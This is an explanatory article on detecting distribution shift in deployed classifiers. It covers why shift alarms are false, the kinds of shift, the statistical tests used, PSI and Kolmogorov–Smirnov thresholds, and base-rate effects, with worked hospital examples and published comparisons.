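# Detecting distribution shift in deployed classifiers: how false alarms arise and how to control them

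## What a shift alarm claims and how it can be false

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, or patients into ill and healthy. Its developers fit it to past cases whose correct classes, or labels, they know, validate it on other labelled cases, and deploy it on cases whose labels nobody knows yet. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or validate a classifier and the data it receives in use. The scoping review *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* describes a widely used sepsis alert that had to be taken out of service during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to a changed mix of patients. Many organisations therefore monitor their classifiers with software that compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm when the two differ by more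 than a set amount.

Many shift alarms are false, and they are false in different ways because people read different claims into them. The weakest claim is that the data have changed. An engineer who starts retraining a classifier because of an alarm is also assuming that the change has made the classifier perform worse. Some monitors name the type of change as well. Evidence that supports the weakest claim is often not enough to support the others.

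### Why monitors work without labels

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to detect a disease that 10% of its patients have. The classifier's only input is a blood marker, which is high in 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and normal in the rest. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and 80 of them have a high marker. Another 90 of the 900 healthy patients also have a high marker. The classifier flags all 170 patients with a high marker and gives each a 47% probability of disease, since 80 of the 170 are ill. It gives the other 830 a probability of about 2% and misses the 20 of them who are ill.

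The hospital could monitor the classifier by counting its mistakes if it learned immediately who was ill, but it usually has to wait for these labels. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. One predicted transfer to intensive care, and its labels arrived after one to three days. About 9% of its cases were transferred, which is close to the prevalence in the example. Labels took 3 to 14 days for a sepsis model and two to eight weeks for a diagnostic aid in specialist clinics. The wait can be longer in other fields. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that a lender may learn of a default only months after granting the loan.

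Some labels never arrive, as when a patient goes home without a confirming test. The classifier can alter others. If a warning leads to early treatment and the patient recovers on the ward, the record shows no transfer to intensive care, and the correct warning looks like a mistake. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts in-hospital death across seven Toronto hospitals. They judged it impractical to wait until performance visibly deteriorated, and built a monitor that needs no labels.

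Most monitors watch the classifier's inputs or outputs. Because these data are unlabelled, they give direct evidence of whether something has changed but only indirect evidence of whether the classifier still works. Leest and colleagues describe the usual drift metrics as only weakly correlated with actual loss of performance.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for the inputs and Y for the correct label, P for probabilities in the reference data and Q for probabilities in the new data. The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into factors in two ways:

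P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes from P(X) to a different Q(X), but Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X), so the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. For example, a new referral clinic might send the hospital more patients with a high marker, each of whom still has a 47% chance of being ill.

Under label shift, the class proportions change, so Q(Y) differs from P(Y), but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so Q(X | Y) = P(X | Y). For example, an outbreak might double the prevalence to 20% while the marker is still high in 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms.

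Concept shift is a change in how the label Y depends on the input X, so that Q(Y | X) differs from P(Y | X). If a popular new drug raises the marker in healthy people, a high marker becomes weaker evidence of disease.

The definitions of label shift and concept shift overlap because label shift usually changes P(Y | X) too, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes. When prevalence rises to 20%, 160 of every 240 flagged patients are ill, so the proportion rises from 47% to 67%. It is therefore clearer to reserve the term "concept shift" for changes that new class proportions alone cannot explain.

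A real change may not fit any single definition of shift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives a medical example in which a flu season changes how many people have a disease, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. Neither the covariate shift assumption nor the label shift assumption holds in that case.

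### How a test turns a difference into an alarm

Most detectors use a hypothesis test. The hospital keeps a reference sample, a large set of past patients that it treats as normal, and each week compares it with a window, the batch of recent patients. The standard question, as stated in *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), is whether the two sets of inputs come from the same distribution. A test statistic summarizes the difference between them in one number, such as the gap between this week's share of high markers and the usual 17%.

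That share varies from week to week even when nothing has changed. In a window of 400 independent patients, its standard deviation is √(0.17 × 0.83 / 400), or 1.9 percentage points, so it differs from 17% by more than 3.7 points in about one week in twenty by chance alone. A hospital that sets its alarm threshold at 3.7 points therefore has a false alarm rate (the rate at which the detector alarms when nothing has changed) of 5% a week. The average run length, which is the expected number of checks until the first false alarm, is then 20 weekly checks, so frequent checking needs its own methods.

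Suppose that this week's share is 21%. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed, is then about 0.03. This does not mean there is a 3% chance that nothing has changed, because the calculation assumes that nothing has changed. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this error first among 25 misinterpretations. The paper adds that a p-value tests every assumption behind it at once. A small one may mean that the population has changed, or that the patients in the window were not independent of one another.

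Power is the chance that the detector alarms when a given shift has occurred. If the outbreak raises the expected share of high markers to 24%, a detector using a window of 400 patients catches it in about 94% of weeks. With a window of 100, and a threshold widened to keep the same 5% false alarm rate, it catches the shift in just under half. Power also depends on the size of the shift. In image experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, one detector caught large shifts 54% of the time from 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to do as well on small ones. Tests also differ in how much data they need. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that detection on aerial and satellite photographs generally improved with window size, but one method scored highly even with the smallest window.

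A shift alarm is a claim about a population, whereas out-of-distribution detection usually means flagging single odd inputs. One patient with an impossible blood reading is an odd input, but is not evidence that the population has changed. In the outbreak, every patient looks ordinary and only the proportions are new. Rabanser and colleagues say that their method cannot decide whether a particular image is abnormal, and they suggest outlier detection for cases where only a tenth of the images are abnormal. The error rates of the two tasks are not comparable either. With 400 patients a week, a 1% false alarm rate per patient produces four false flags a week on average, while a 1% rate per weekly window produces one false alarm in about two years.

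### Three kinds of false alarm

An alarm can be false because the distribution has not changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census income data and drew each day's batch from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. The population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring, sorts values into bins and adds up the differences in the bins' shares. With the customary industry threshold of 0.2 and 50 records a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days. At 100 records it did so on 29 days, at 150 on about 12, and at 200 on fewer than two. Fifty records spread over ten bins leave about five in each, and counts that small vary widely by chance, but the threshold does not adjust for batch size.

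The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and accounts for sample size, raised an alarm on fewer than 0.5 days on average, below the 1.5 days expected from a true 5% rate. The exact counts are uncertain because they come from one dataset and five random repeats, but a fixed threshold that ignores sample size will cause the same problem on any dataset.

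In other cases the change is real but harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas draw the line with a tolerance ε that the user fixes in advance. If R is the classifier's expected loss, for instance its error rate, a shift is harmful when

R(new data) > R(reference data) + ε

and harmless otherwise. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise defines harm as excessive loss of performance. An alarm about a harmless shift is true as a statement about the data and false as a reason to intervene.

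Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between the training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly more to the right than those in the test set. The test for a difference gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, but their check on the classifier's accuracy indicated that the shift was harmless. They saw the same with photographs of objects divided by viewing angle, where the detector found an obvious shift but the classifier did no worse.

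Larger windows prevent the stability index's chance alarms but make alarms about harmless shifts more frequent, because a test with enough data will detect a difference of any size. Greenland and colleagues warn that very minor effects can reach statistical significance in large studies. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) identifies this sensitivity to harmless change as the weakness of tests that use only inputs.

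Staff also cannot judge harm from how important a change seems. Two of the Toronto hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, with a high-sensitivity version, and the monitor that Subasri and colleagues ran detected no shift. At another hospital, the number of tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and for D-dimer, a marker of clotting, changed, which seems less important. The monitor detected both changes, and the model became worse at ranking patients with respiratory disease by risk.

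The remaining possibility is that the change is real, and perhaps harmful, but the alarm names it wrongly. Suppose that the share of high markers in the hospital rises from 17% to 24% and the monitor reports covariate shift. The same rise fits label shift exactly, and the consequences differ:

| Per 1,000 patients | Before | After, if label shift | After, if covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 170 | 240 | 240 |
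| Ill | 100 | 200 | 131 |
| Ill but missed | 20 | 40 | 18 |
| Healthy but flagged | 90 | 80 | 127 |
| Total mistakes | 110 | 120 | 145 |

The number of missed patients doubles under label shift but falls slightly under covariate shift, where the extra mistakes are healthy people sent for further tests. A hospital that mistook one shift for the other would therefore prepare for the wrong kind of error.

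More unlabelled data would not show whether a shift is covariate shift or label shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) assumes samples so large that the input distribution is known perfectly, and the two still cannot be told apart from the data alone. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this ambiguity also affects error estimates. In its example, the inputs form two bell curves, one for each class, and the proportions of the two change. Every classifier then has one error rate under covariate shift and a different one under label shift, so any method that estimates the error correctly in one case must get it wrong in the other. Telling the two cases apart takes outside knowledge, such as news of an outbreak, or a few fresh labels.

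A fault in the data supply can also cause a mislabelled alarm. Leest and colleagues work with a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less or because a failed database operation replaces their activity counts with zeros. The researchers tested a standard method of estimating performance, which assumes that the population has changed and reweights old labelled records to match the new inputs. When listening had truly fallen, the method's estimate of the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was off by 0.01. When the database had failed, it was off by 0.16, while assuming no change in performance gave an error of 0.09.

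### Two senses of calibration

In this field, "calibrated" has two unrelated meanings. A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if they match outcomes, so that about 80% of the cases given an 80% probability turn out correct. An alarm threshold is calibrated if its actual false alarm rate equals the stated one. A system can have either kind of calibration without the other. After the outbreak, for example, the hospital's classifier still gives flagged patients a 47% chance of illness when 67% of them are ill, so its probabilities are not calibrated. This doesn't affect the calibration of the 3.7-point alarm threshold, because its 5% false alarm rate applies to weeks in which nothing has changed.

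An overconfident detector has error bars that are too narrow, so it raises too many false alarms. Suppose the hospital's patients arrive in clusters, from the same households and care homes, so that 400 of them carry only as much information as 100 independent ones. The true standard deviation of the weekly share is then 3.8 points, twice what the hospital calculated, and the share crosses the 3.7-point threshold in about a third of the weeks in which nothing has changed, rather than the stated 5%.

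Gaps this wide or wider occur in practice. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation* (2026), thresholds that gave a 5% false alarm rate on shuffled records gave alarm rates of 68% to 99% on the same records in their original order. Part of the excess came from dependence between neighbouring records and the rest from real drift in the streams, so narrow error bars did not cause all of those alarms.

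Overconfidence, where a classifier's stated probabilities are higher than its accuracy warrants, usually has the opposite effect and masks a loss of accuracy. A monitor that infers accuracy from the classifier's confidence raises no alarm if confidence holds up while accuracy falls. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), accuracy on unfamiliar varieties of familiar classes dropped by 29 to 40 points on three image datasets, while confidence dropped by only 2 to 16. Kopanitsa also found that probabilities became less reliable in hospital use. The intensive-care model kept most of its ability to rank patients by risk, but its calibration worsened. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and lower when they are too extreme, fell from 1.01 at validation to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that.

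An overconfident detector raises alarms when there is no damage, while overconfidence in the classifier lets damage go undetected. Wider error bars reduce alarms from a detector that raises too many, but they further delay alarms from a monitor that already misses damage.

### How often an alarm is right

When harmful shift is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it has a calibrated threshold and high power. Suppose harmful shift occurs in 2% of weeks, and the detector alarms in 90% of those weeks and in 5% of the others. Correct alarms then occur in 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% of all weeks, and false alarms in 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9%. Alarms therefore occur in 6.7% of weeks, and about 27% of them (1.8 / 6.7) are correct.

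People who expect a figure near 90% or 95% commit the base-rate fallacy by focusing on the quality of the test and neglecting how rare the event is. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) illustrates this with medical screening, where even a very accurate test for a rare disease produces many false positives. The problem is larger in computer security, where an analyst must examine every false positive. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that networks carry so much traffic that even a small false alarm rate produces an enormous number of false alarms.

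Increasing power barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. Even if a detector never missed a harmful shift, only 29% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% while keeping power at 90% raises that share to 65%, although in practice a stricter threshold lowers power somewhat unless the window also grows.

The calculation so far leaves out harmless shifts. Suppose they occur in another 10% of weeks and the detector, which cannot distinguish them from harmful ones, also catches 90% of them. Then only 12% of alarms indicate a harmful shift. Eliminating every chance alarm would raise that to just 17%, because most of the remaining alarms would be correct detections of harmless shifts.

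## Choosing what to watch and which test to run

Which numbers a detector compares largely determines how many harmless shifts it reports. The hospital's classifier has one input with two possible values, so counting high markers is enough. But an image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and the mortality model that Subasri and colleagues monitored takes 91 features. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of what to measure as a trade-off. A narrow measure is sensitive to the shift its designers expected but may miss others, while a broad one covers more kinds of shift but is less sensitive to each.

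### How the standard detector works

Suppose a classifier sorts images of digits into ten classes. For each image in the reference sample and in the window, the detector records the classifier's ten probabilities, one per digit, which reduces 784 pixel values to ten numbers. It then compares the two samples one digit at a time, which gives ten p-values, and raises an alarm if the smallest is below 0.005, the overall level of 0.05 divided by ten. This division, called the Bonferroni correction, keeps the overall false alarm rate from exceeding 5% even though the detector runs ten tests.

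*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls the same sequence, a reduction followed by a two-sample test, typical of the field. Most such detectors repeat the calculation over the whole reference sample at every check, so monitoring slows as that sample grows.

### Which numbers to compare

Raw features need no preparation and leave nothing out. With 784 pixels, however, the Bonferroni correction requires at least one pixel to have a p-value below about 0.00006, so the test may miss a shift that changes many pixels slightly.

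Principal component analysis replaces the features with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the reference data's variation as possible. Rabanser and colleagues kept 32 sums, which held roughly 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Tests on these sums miss a shift confined to the discarded variation. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) constructed such a shift for two chest X-ray classifiers by moving the data in a direction that the 64 sums it kept did not capture, and none of its six tests raised an alarm.

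An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each input to a short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the input. It can capture patterns that weighted sums cannot. Rabanser and colleagues found that an autoencoder with random weights detected shift about as well as a trained one.

Monitoring the classifier's own outputs takes the least extra computation, since the classifier already produces them. It is also justified in theory under label shift. If a share π of the hospital's patients is ill, the classifier flags a share 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.7π of all patients, so any change in prevalence changes the share flagged. The same holds with more classes, provided no two mixtures of classes produce the same mixture of predictions. There is no such guarantee under covariate shift, although *MAGDiff* (2023) notes that output tests tend to work well there too.

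A detector can use either the classifier's full predicted probabilities or only its predicted classes. Using only the predicted classes loses useful information, because the classifier's typical confidence can fall from 95% to 60% while it still predicts every class as often as before.

The remaining option is to train a second classifier to tell old data from new. The engineer labels reference cases as old and window cases as new, trains the classifier on half of them, and tests it on the other half. If it does better than guessing, the two samples differ. It can also rank the new cases by how unlike the old ones they are, so staff know where to start looking. However, it must be retrained for every window. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes this as highly impractical for continuous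 monitoring.

No choice of representation can reveal a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. If the hospital adopts a stricter definition of the disease, fewer flagged patients count as ill, but the markers and the classifier's outputs don't change.

### Four tests and what they miss

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one number at a time. Let F(z) be the share of a sample with values at or below z. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

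D = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_window(z)|

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) found that this test, corrected for the number of features, is very suitable for detecting shifts in the mean. The test also helps locate a shift, because each feature has its own p-value. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) gives this as a common reason for testing features individually.

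Testing features separately misses changes in how they relate to one another. Suppose the hospital adds a second blood marker, and each marker is high in half of all patients. If the two used to be high in the same patients and are now high in different ones, every patient has a new combination of results, yet D is zero for both markers. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, found this weakness in simulated data where only the link between inputs and class changed. Feature-by-feature tests missed every shift in two of five families of data, while tests on all the columns jointly caught every shift in all five. The class label was one of the columns, so the joint tests may have succeeded partly by detecting a change in class proportions.

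Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole cases. It starts from a kernel, a measure of similarity between two cases x and y that is near 1 when they are close and near 0 when they are far apart. Rabanser and colleagues used

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

with σ set to the median distance between cases. The statistic is then

MMD² = (average k within the reference sample) + (average k within the window) − 2 × (average k between the two)

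If both samples come from the same distribution, cases are as similar across samples as within them, and the result is close to zero.

A permutation test turns MMD² into a p-value. The detector pools all the cases, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD². If b of B shuffles give a value at least as large as the observed value, then p = (1 + b) / (1 + B). With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

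Shuffling is valid only if the cases are interchangeable when the distribution hasn't changed. Roschewitz and colleagues studied mammograms, where each examination consists of four images of one woman. They shuffled whole examinations because separating related images would have inflated the false alarm rate. MMD also requires a lot of computation for large samples, since the amount grows with the square of the sample size, and it loses power when each case has many features.

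The chi-squared test compares counts, such as the number of cases in each predicted class. With O for an observed count and E for the count expected if both samples shared the same proportions,

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose the hospital's classifier flagged 1,700 of 10,000 reference patients and 84 of the 400 in this week's window. If the proportions were equal, we would expect about 69 flags in the window. X² is 4.3 and the p-value is about 0.04, so the detector raises an alarm at the 5% level. It would not have raised one if the classifier had still flagged 17% of patients but with much less confidence.

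The binomial test suits a classifier trained to tell old data from new because, if nothing has changed, each of its answers on held-out cases has a 50% chance of being right. Suppose a window of 100 new cases is matched with 100 reference cases, and half of each is used for training. The classifier then learns from only 50 new cases, and it must get at least 61 of the 100 held-out cases right for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

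### Which combinations detect the most

Rabanser and colleagues compared these options on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They created ten kinds of shift: random noise at three strengths, rotation and similar distortions at three strengths, adversarial changes (small alterations computed to fool the classifier), removal of part of one class, and two combinations. They varied the share of images affected and the window size, from 10 to 10,000 images. They repeated every experiment on five random splits of the data and used a level of 0.05 throughout. The table gives the percentage of shifts detected.

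| Numbers compared | Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Principal components | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 11 | 36 | 54 | 63 |
| Untrained autoencoder | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Classifier's probabilities | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Predicted classes | Chi-squared | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
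| Old-versus-new classifier | Binomial | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14 | 28 | 55 | not run |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | not run |
| Classifier's probabilities | MMD | 16 | 35 | 50 | not run |

Separate tests on the classifier's probabilities did best overall. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the Bonferroni correction to put separate tests at a disadvantage against MMD. They ran MMD on at most 1,000 images because it requires so much computation.

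These percentages are averages over a particular set of shifts, and detection rates varied widely from one shift to another. Using the classifier's probabilities, the detector caught strong noise 63% of the time with 100 images and every time with 10,000. It caught weak noise 3% of the time with 100 images and 10% with 10,000. For removal of part of one class, the rates were 7% and 70%.

A rough calculation explains the figures for the missing class. The researchers removed a tenth, half or all of the images in one of ten equal classes, which lowers its share from 10% to 9.1%, 5.3% or zero. If the classifier recognises that class almost perfectly, the largest gap D is about 0.9, 4.7 or 10 percentage points. With 10,000 reference images and ten tests, D has to exceed about 17 points to trigger an alarm from a window of 100 images, so all three removals are usually too small to detect. For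 a window of 10,000 images, the threshold drops to 2.5 points. Only the two larger removals exceed it, which gives a detection rate of about two thirds.

The table does not include false alarm rates. Rabanser and colleagues ran their detectors on unshifted data, but five splits are too few to check a 5% rate. A detector with a true rate of 20% has about a one in three chance of raising no alarms in all five. Pullu and colleagues later filled part of this gap. They reproduced three of the methods with average errors of three to five percentage points, then ran a faster approximation of MMD on 60 unshifted comparisons at each sample size. Its false alarm rates were consistent with 5%.

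Other comparisons still measure only detection. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* calculates its detection rate from alarms on shifted windows only, so a detector can score well by raising alarms often.

### Correct alarms that call for no action

The harmless shifts in MNIST's sixes and in the photographs divided by viewing angle matter more for false alarms than the ranking does. Researchers had generally treated MNIST's official split into training and test images as random. Rabanser and colleagues traced the shift between the two to the sixes by looking at the images that the old-versus-new classifier had identified as most unusual.

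They then compared the two sets of sixes pixel by pixel, which explains the strict threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 0.05 divided by the 784 pixels. They had picked the sixes because the two sets looked different, which makes the p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ somewhat too small. Multiplying it by ten to allow for the choice of digit would still leave it far below the threshold.

The photographs come from COIL-100, which shows 100 objects from all sides. When the researchers shuffled the photographs before dividing them, the detector correctly found no shift. It raised an alarm when they put views from 0° to 175° in the reference data and views from 180° to 355° in the new data.

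Both alarms are right because the test asks only whether the two distributions are equal, and they are not. Whether the classifier suffers depends on something else as well. Let e(x) be the probability that it makes a mistake on input x. If the correct labels for each input stay the same, its error rate changes by

Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] · e(x)

The test responds to Q(x) − P(x), not to e(x). In COIL-100, the old and new views do not overlap, so P and Q differ as much as possible. But if the classifier is equally likely to make a mistake on every view, old or new, e(x) is constant, so the positive and negative differences cancel and the sum is zero.

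An engineer who receives such an alarm has nothing to repair. If the change is permanent, the alarm will return at almost every check until someone updates the reference sample.

The same thing happens outside benchmarks. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, followed a classifier for 14 chest conditions through 239,235 X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. A detector that combined an autoencoder with the classifier's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, while the classifier's average ability to rank patients by risk stayed stable. The evidence that this shift was harmless is weaker than for COIL-100, because an average over 14 conditions can hide a decline in one. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, average scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual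 conditions changed more.

### What later comparisons revise

The old-versus-new classifier does not rank low in every comparison. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) used 130,486 retinal photographs to compare it with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the outputs and a version of MMD with a learned kernel. It performed best overall, and its false alarm rate was close to the set level. With 500 training images, it detected every shift towards poorer image quality or towards patients with other illnesses.

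It still needs a lot of data to detect a subtle shift. It was the only method that detected a change in the proportion of men and women, and it needed 30,000 training images to do so 79% of the time. Its detection rate also depends on the design of the network. In one test on image quality, replacing a deep network with a shallow one reduced the rate from 100% to 18%.

Tests on the classifier's outputs work well for some shifts but miss others. Roschewitz and colleagues compared output tests with MMD on image features, using X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. Output tests were clearly better at detecting a change in how common a disease was. But they caught fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of men and women in chest X-rays, and only 25% of scanner changes in a test on 250 mammography examinations. Most of the feature tests caught at least 80% of those scanner changes. The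 best features came from networks trained without labels, probably because training for one diagnosis discards details irrelevant to it.

Rabanser and colleagues tested mostly changes that disturb a classifier, such as noise, distortion and missing classes, and these changes favour output tests. For health records, Subasri and colleagues tried several combinations on artificial shifts and chose yet another one, the classifier's outputs with MMD.

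Roschewitz and colleagues recommend running an output test and a feature test together, and correcting for the extra test. With 1,000 images, their combined detector detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time. Its false alarm rate stayed near 5% except on mammograms, where it was somewhat higher.

Such a detector also reports more harmless shifts, and an experiment by Badea and colleagues shows why. The last layer of their X-ray classifiers computes the outputs z from 1,024 features h as z = Wh + b, where W is a table of weights. Adding any δ with Wδ = 0 to the features leaves the outputs unchanged, because W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b. With so many features and only 18 outputs, many such changes exist. The researchers added such changes to the features of 2,000 X-rays. The feature test raised an alarm in all six cases and the output test in none, although the shift could not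 have affected any diagnosis.

Ordinary image changes, such as blur, noise and altered brightness, produce a similar pattern. Across 30 such changes, the feature test raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output test 52%. Each test raised only one or two false alarms in 30 unaltered windows, so a looser threshold for the feature test does not explain the gap. Typically, about 87% of the features' movement, measured by squared distance, was in directions that had no effect on the five diagnoses under study.

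Feature tests can also miss a shift that matters. In another experiment, with two other networks, Badea and colleagues raised every output by the same amount, which made the probabilities less accurate. The output test detected all four of the larger changes, while the feature test detected none. A team troubled mainly by harmless alarms should therefore start by testing the outputs. If it adds a feature test, it should report the result separately, as a reason to check scanners and data feeds rather than to retrain.

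Some columns should be left out of the comparison. Pullu and colleagues monitored a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds product recommendations at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They planted artificial shifts in some sections and left others untouched. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests raised an alarm in every untouched section, and MMD did so in 98% of them, though the cause of the MMD alarms is uncertain. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarms came from two columns of identification numbers, which differed between the reference sample and the windows because the rows came from different parts of the data. The gap D in those columns was about 0.20 whether or not a shift was present, while the planted shift produced a gap of only 0.06. The researchers suggest drawing both samples in the same way or dropping the identifiers.

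One untouched section differed from the reference data in a more meaningful way, with product collections that were 19% larger on average. The faster version of MMD raised an alarm there but not in most other untouched sections. That alarm was also correct, but the table does not record real outcomes, so nobody can tell whether the recommendations in that section were worse.

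## Setting the threshold

Once a team has chosen which numbers to compare, it has to decide how large a difference should raise an alarm. Monitoring tools usually come with a default threshold, but the right threshold depends on the amount of data and the number of features checked, so the default often gives the wrong false alarm rate even in a single round of checks.

### The population stability index

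Let p be a bin's share of the reference sample and q its share of the window. The population stability index, or PSI, is then

PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q / p)

with the sum taken over all bins. In the hospital's outbreak, the share of high markers rises from 17% to 24% and the share of normal ones falls from 83% to 76%, so

PSI = 0.07 · ln(0.24 / 0.17) − 0.07 · ln(0.76 / 0.83) ≈ 0.03

Most teams judge the result by fixed cut-offs. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Edward Lewis, who took a value below 0.10 to mean no action was needed and a value above 0.25 to mean a material change. Other guides put the upper cut-off at 0.2, including *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, and Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*. The outbreak barely registers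 by any of these standards, although it doubles the number of ill patients the classifier misses.

Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that people use such cut-offs without reference to error rates. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, sets out the result that Yurdakul later published with Joshua Naranjo. Suppose the window has n records, the reference sample has m, and there are B bins. If nothing has changed and the records are independent, then approximately

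PSI ~ (1/n + 1/m) · χ²(B − 1)

where χ²(B − 1) is a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, which averages B − 1.

With ten bins and a reference sample large enough to make 1/m negligible, PSI therefore averages 9/n by chance alone. For a window of 50 records, that is 0.18, just under the cut-off of 0.2. PSI exceeds 0.2 when the chi-squared variable exceeds 0.2n, which is 10 for 50 records and 20 for 100. This happens about 35% of the time with 50 records and 1.8% of the time with 100.

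To get a 5% false alarm rate with ten bins, the PSI cut-off should be 16.9 · (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sample sizes. That comes to 0.34 for two samples of 100 and 0.034 for two samples of 1,000, so a cut-off of 0.2 is too low for the smaller samples and about six times too high for the larger ones. The cut-off falls as samples grow because the part of PSI that comes from chance shrinks. Minitab instead suggests that larger thresholds may suit larger samples, because PSI tends to increase with sample size.

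The term 1/m matters unless the reference sample is much larger than the window. In Ba's simulation, with five bins and a reference sample the same size as the window, leaving the term out raised the false alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

The chi-squared formula is an approximation and is least accurate for rare, large values. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million unshifted samples with ten equal bins. At a cut-off of 0.25, the false alarm rate was 23.6% for samples of 50 records and 0.86% for samples of 100, while the formula gives about 19% and 0.3%. They also simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.1. The measured PSI exceeded 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but only 0.03% of samples of 500. With this cut-off, whether a bank rebuilt its model would depend mostly on how many borrowers it had.

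Empty bins also cause a problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Potgieter and colleagues leave such bins out of the sum. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes an anomaly detector for shipping data, replaces a share of zero with one in a million. An empty bin that held 10% of the reference sample then adds 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.000001), or 1.15, to the sum, which is far above any usual cut-off. With 50 records and ten equal bins, at least one bin is empty about 5% of the time, and the detector raises an alarm each time.

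### Large samples and trivial differences

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test adjusts for sample size, and in large samples this creates the opposite problem. At the 5% level, its threshold for the gap D is about

1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m)

At a 5% false alarm rate, the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raises an alarm when the largest gap between the samples' cumulative distributions exceeds 0.061 for two samples of 1,000, or 0.0019 for two samples of a million. The test can therefore detect much smaller changes in larger samples. If patients' ages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years, a gap of 0.061 corresponds to a rise of about three years in average age. A gap of 0.0019 corresponds to a rise of about five weeks, which is too small to justify retraining a hospital's classifier.

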